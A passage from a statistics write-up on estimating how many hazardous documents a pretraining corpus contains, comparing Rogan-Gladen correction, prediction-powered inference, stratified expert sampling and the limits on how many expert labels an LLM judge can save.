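### Correcting the count with known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, and the usual correction carries the names of Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a language model. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share of documents that the judge flags, and $Se$ and $Sp$ its sensitivity and specificity. Some flags fall on hazardous documents and the rest on harmless ones, so

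$$p = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this is $(0.01094 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.99 - 1)$, or 0.1%, as it should be.

Llama's labels in *Deep Ignorance* show how much the prevalence estimate depends on the error rates. O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 74,865 documents that matched a keyword list, and it flagged 8,538 of them (11.4%). The keyword list matches 8.42% of the corpus, so the raw estimate for the whole corpus is 0.96%.

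| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Proxies among the keyword documents | Proxies in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.4% | 0.96% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 9.7% | 0.81% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 10.9% | 0.92% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 0.15% |

The error rates in this table are invented, because nobody has published Llama's real ones. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate by about a tenth. Lowering the specificity from 0.97 to 0.90 divides it by more than five, from 3.3 million proxy documents to 0.6 million in a corpus of 410 million. The lower specificity is plausible, since the prompt told Llama to flag borderline text. If the specificity were below 88.6%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, because the expected false positives alone would outnumber Llama's flags.

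The calculation also assumes that the 74,865 pages were a random sample of those the keyword list picked out, which the paper does not state. It counts no proxies in the other 91.58% of the corpus. If one in 200 of those documents were a proxy, that would add 0.46 percentage points to the prevalence, three times the lowest estimate in the table.

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter classifier removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. This does not independently support the raw figure of 0.96%, because the classifier was trained on Llama's labels.

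### How well the error rates must be known

A team estimates the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with expert labels, so those rates are uncertain too. Suppose experts read 200 harmless pages from the keyword documents and find a specificity of 97%. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, is about 1.2 percentage points. In the formula, this uncertainty alone gives the corpus estimate of 0.81% a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, while the 74,865 model labels contribute only 0.01. With that many model labels, the team would need more expert labels to make the estimate noticeably more precise.

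The number of expert labels needed becomes impractical at low prevalence. In the opening example, a team that measured the specificity as 98.9% instead of 99% would get an estimate slightly below zero. To reduce the uncertainty from specificity to a tenth of the true prevalence, experts would have to read about a million harmless documents. They could reach the same accuracy without any model by reading a random sample of about 100,000 documents.

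One practical advantage of the correction is that a team can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which discusses the scoring of models' answers, points out that this is possible because both figures describe the judge, provided that they stay stable. For a corpus, that means the harmless documents in the test must resemble those in the corpus. Suppose Llama had a specificity of 99% on ordinary web pages and 90% on pages full of virology terms. A team that applied the first figure to the keyword documents would estimate a corpus prevalence of 0.98%, instead of the 0.15% that the second figure gives.

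One remedy is to let the error rates differ between kinds of document. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and one version of its method lets those rates vary between groups. According to the paper, most projects either treat the judge's labels as true or apply rough fixes such as averaging over several prompts.

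### Prediction-powered inference

A team can do without the error rates if experts label a random sample of the same corpus. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions. For a share or an average, the method uses an estimator that survey statisticians already knew. The team takes the model's estimate for the whole corpus and subtracts the average amount by which the model overshoots on the documents that experts have read.

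Let the model label $N$ documents and experts label another $n$, which the model labels too. Write $f_i$ for the model's label and $Y_i$ for the expert's, with 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

$$\hat{\pi}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j)$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f - Y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

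The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. Its basic form assumes that both samples come from the same population and that the model's predictions don't depend on the expert-labeled data. A team therefore can't reuse the documents it tuned the prompt on as the expert-labeled sample.

Suppose a model labels 100,000 invented documents and flags 2% of them. Experts read a separate random sample of 1,000.

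| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Expert does not flag | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 20 documents in the sample and the experts flagged 10, so the model overestimates prevalence by 1.0 percentage point. Subtracting this from the model's 2.0% gives a combined estimate of 1.0%. The experts' labels alone also give 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.31 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.38 points, so adding 100,000 model labels made the estimate less precise.

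The method counts every document the model flags as hazardous, although only 8 of 20 flags are correct. Suppose that by chance the experts' sample had contained 30 flagged documents instead of 20, of which 12 were hazardous, and that the experts had again found two hazards the model missed. The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 1.4%, which is too high because the sample contained too many flagged documents. The combined method would correct for the surplus but subtract too much, giving 0.4%.

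Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by weighting the model's contribution:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses the experts alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the untuned version. The best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

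For yes-or-no labels and a large $N$, $\lambda^*$ is close to the hazard rate among flagged documents minus the rate among unflagged ones. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.39, so each surplus flag counts as 0.39 of a hazard. The estimate from the unlucky sample is then 1.0%, instead of 1.4% or 0.4%. The original sample's estimate is still 1.0%, and its standard error falls to 0.26 percentage points.

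| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same 1,000 documents | 1.0% | 0.47 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| Experts alone | 1.0% | 0.31 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.0% | 0.26 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the experts' sample only to measure the judge and ignores what that sample shows about prevalence. It also fails badly with a weak judge. If a judge flags hazardous and harmless documents at the same rate, the formula divides by zero. In that case, the tuned method sets $\lambda$ to zero and relies on the experts' labels.

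Experiments on real data showed the same pattern. *PPI++* estimated the share of spiral galaxies in more than a million telescope images using an accurate image classifier. Tuning hardly mattered, and the tuned and untuned versions both gave much narrower intervals than the human labels alone. With 1,596 observations of deforestation in the Amazon, the untuned version did worse than the trusted labels alone once most of the observations were labeled, and the tuned version did better than either.

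The claim that tuning does no harm holds for large samples. It may not hold here, even with a thousand expert labels, because $\lambda^*$ depends mainly on the eight documents that both the model and the experts flagged.

### Choosing which documents the experts read

Random sampling uses the experts' time inefficiently. In the example, they read 980 documents that the model had not flagged and only 20 that it had, although the flagged documents include four-fifths of the hazardous ones. The team can instead use stratified sampling, in which they sample flagged and unflagged documents separately, as in the earlier test of a model judge, and choose how many to draw from each group.

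Let $W_1$ be the share of the corpus that the model flags, and $\pi_1$ the hazard rate that experts find there, with $W_0$ and $\pi_0$ for the unflagged part. The estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = W_1\pi_1 + W_0\pi_0 = 0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.00204 = 1.0\%$$

If experts read $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ unflagged documents, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{W_1^2\,\pi_1(1-\pi_1)}{n_1} + \frac{W_0^2\,\pi_0(1-\pi_0)}{n_0}}$$

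For a fixed total number of documents read, the standard error is smallest when the number read in each part is proportional to $W\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, which gives 181 flagged and 819 unflagged documents.

| How the experts' 1,000 documents are divided | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| At random, with the tuned estimate | 0.26 |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 0.20 |
| 181 flagged, 819 unflagged | 0.17 |

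Experts would have to read about 3,400 documents to reach 0.17 with a plain random sample and no model. At five minutes per document and Mercor's lowest rate, reading 1,000 documents costs about $5,400 and reading 3,400 costs about $18,400.

The calculation suggests that experts should spend most of their time on documents the model did not flag, although many teams would first check the flagged ones, as Anthropic's researchers did with their filter. The flagged part is only 2% of the corpus, so even a rough estimate of its hazard rate gives a good estimate of its contribution to the overall prevalence. The unflagged part is 49 times as big, so a small change in its hazard rate changes the overall prevalence a great deal. If experts split their reading evenly between the two parts, 95% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the unflagged documents. Experts who read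 only flagged documents could establish that the prevalence is at least about 0.8%, but could not set an upper limit.

The ideal split depends on the miss rate, which the team doesn't know in advance. The estimate here comes from two missed documents among 980, and the true rate could plausibly range from about 0.025% to 0.74%. The best number of flagged documents for experts to label would be about 390 at the low end and about 105 at the high end. In either case, experts would spend most of their time on unflagged documents, so the team can start from a guess.

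The same small numbers make the standard error doubtful. Experts should expect to find one or two hazards among 819 unflagged documents, but there is a 19% chance that they find none, in which case the formula would treat the miss rate as exactly zero. An exact interval for a proportion is safer. With two hazards in 980 documents, this interval shows that misses could contribute from 0.02 to 0.72 percentage points to the prevalence.

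Finding a subset of the unflagged documents where misses are concentrated would help more than having experts read more documents. Suppose a keyword list picks out unflagged documents that make up 8% of the corpus and have a hazard rate of 2%. The remaining unflagged documents, 90% of the corpus, have a rate of 0.044%, and overall prevalence is still 1.0%. If experts read 245 flagged documents, 280 from the keyword subset and 475 from the remaining unflagged documents, the standard error falls from 0.17 to 0.13 percentage points.

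### Documents chosen because models disagree

Experts often label documents for purposes other than estimating prevalence, and reusing those labels can bias the estimate. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, use disagreement among models to choose texts for human review, so the reviewed texts are not representative of the corpus.

Suppose several models disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 documents. Of these, 600 are hazardous, as are 400 of the other 98,000, so the true prevalence is 1%. Experts read 500 documents from each group and find 150 hazardous documents among the disputed ones and two among the rest. Pooling the two samples gives an estimate of 152 in 1,000, or 15.2%.

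Weighting repairs this, as it did for the sensitivity of a model judge. Each disputed document that the experts read stands for four documents, and each of the others stands for 196. The weighted count is $150 \times 4 + 2 \times 196 = 992$, or 0.99% of the corpus. In general, if document $i$ had a probability $s_i$ of being chosen, and the sum runs over the documents the experts read,

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{Y_i}{s_i}$$

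Prediction-powered inference needs the same weights, because the model's errors on disputed documents differ from its errors on other documents. ppi_py, a Python package for the method, accepts a weight for each labeled document but weights them all equally by default. An analyst who kept the default because they didn't know how the documents were chosen would get a biased estimate with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

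The team should set the sampling rule before anyone reads the documents, give every document some chance of selection, and store that probability with the label. Weighting can't correct for documents that had no chance of selection, or for a sample of "interesting" documents that somebody picked by eye, because the selection probabilities for such a sample are unknown.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

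The tuned estimate in the example was as good as a random sample of about 1,450 expert labels, from 1,000 real ones. That is a modest return on 100,000 model labels, and there is a limit to how much better it can get. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with yes-or-no labels and uniform random sampling, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make expert labels go further than by a factor of

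$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. The factor stays finite however many documents the judge labels, unless the judge is perfect.

Their best-known result is about scoring new models. If the judge is right at least half the time but is no more accurate than the model it is judging, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. In tests on a general-knowledge exam and a chatbot comparison, the savings stayed below that limit except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

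The same algebra applies to a prevalence estimate, which has no model under evaluation, if the share of harmless documents replaces the evaluated model's accuracy. The condition is then that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are hazardous documents. In the example, the judge made 14 mistakes and the sample held 10 hazardous documents, so the limit of one half applies.

For the judge in the opening example, the limit depends heavily on how rare hazards are.

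| True prevalence | Most expert labels the judge can save under random sampling |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would pass most tests of agreement with experts, but at a prevalence of 0.1% it barely reduces the number of expert labels needed. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a high agreement rate does not guarantee any reduction. For example, if 1% of a corpus is hazardous, a judge that flags a random 1% of documents gets the total right on average and agrees with the truth 98% of the time, but its labels are useless because they contain no information about which documents are hazardous.

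The same limit applies to a cheaper human reader, such as a student who labels documents before a specialist does, if the student's mistakes outnumber the hazardous documents.

A labeling team can get around some of the proof's conditions. A judge whose mistakes are rarer than hazardous documents can save more expert labels. By a generalization of the same theorem, a judge with half as many mistakes as there are hazardous documents could reduce the number of expert labels needed to as little as a quarter. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped in the researchers' tests, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

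The most useful way around this limit is to choose documents for expert review based on the model's labels instead of sampling uniformly. Even a model that is a poor substitute for experts can be a very good guide to which documents they should read. In the earlier example, this method made 1,000 expert labels as informative as about 3,400 randomly sampled ones, well over a factor of two. For the judge in the opening example, at a prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives a nearly tenfold reduction in the expert labels needed, compared with 8% under random sampling.

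But that factor of ten requires many expert labels. With only 1,000, experts would read about 700 unflagged documents and almost certainly find no hazards. That result would be compatible with up to about 0.43% of unflagged documents being hazardous, four times the true prevalence in the whole corpus. At such low prevalence, a small team can estimate how many hazardous documents its model finds but can't say much about how many it misses.

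### When the experts' labels are uncertain

All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth, and their standard errors measure only sampling error. If the experts make mistakes, the estimate can be wrong by much more than its confidence interval indicates. An expert's false positives are as much of a problem as a model's, because there are so many harmless documents that even a low false-positive rate produces many errors.

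In the example, experts flagged 10 of 1,000 documents. The Rogan-Gladen formula also works for human labelers, and the following results apply if an expert catches 90% of hazardous documents.

| Expert's specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11% |
| 99.9% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.56% |
| 99% | 0% |

If an expert wrongly flags one harmless document in 200, the true prevalence would be little more than half the flagged rate. If the expert wrongly flags one in 100, all 10 flags could be mistakes. Few teams could tell which error rate their expert has, because measuring a specificity of 99.5% takes many hundreds of documents whose labels are beyond dispute.

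Sampling by the model's verdict increases the effect of expert errors on the prevalence estimate. When experts read 819 of 98,000 unflagged documents, each hazard they report represents about 120 documents and adds 0.12 percentage points to the estimate. If they wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless documents, they would report about four false hazards and raise an estimate of 1.0% to nearly 1.5%. Prediction-powered inference can't detect these errors. When the model correctly passes a document and the expert wrongly flags it, the method treats the disagreement as a miss by the model and raises the estimate.

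Second opinions can reduce the number of harmless documents wrongly flagged as hazardous. If three experts each have a specificity of 99.5% and err independently, their majority wrongly flags fewer than one harmless document in 10,000. Having all three read 1,000 documents would triple the cost, but most of the benefit comes from having two of them reread the few documents that the first expert flagged. For 10 flagged documents, this takes under two hours of expert time, plus the time to read some unflagged documents mixed in so that the experts can't tell which were flagged. Rereading flagged documents doesn't catch hazards that the first expert overlooked, or correct a mistake that all three share, such as not knowing that a method is already in a textbook.

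Some uncertainty remains even if nobody makes a mistake, because the estimate depends on how many experts must flag a document for it to count as hazardous. In the earlier example with two experts, the prevalence was 3% if one flag was enough and 1% if both experts had to flag the document. Labeling more documents would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Methods such as prediction-powered inference commonly assume that every text has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues doubt this for texts that careful readers can reasonably interpret in two ways. They propose reporting bounds instead of a single estimate, using disagreement among models as a cheap measure of the remaining ambiguity. Since models can share blind spots, a biosecurity team that has kept its experts' separate votes would do better to calculate the bounds from those votes and report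 the bounds alongside the sampling error.
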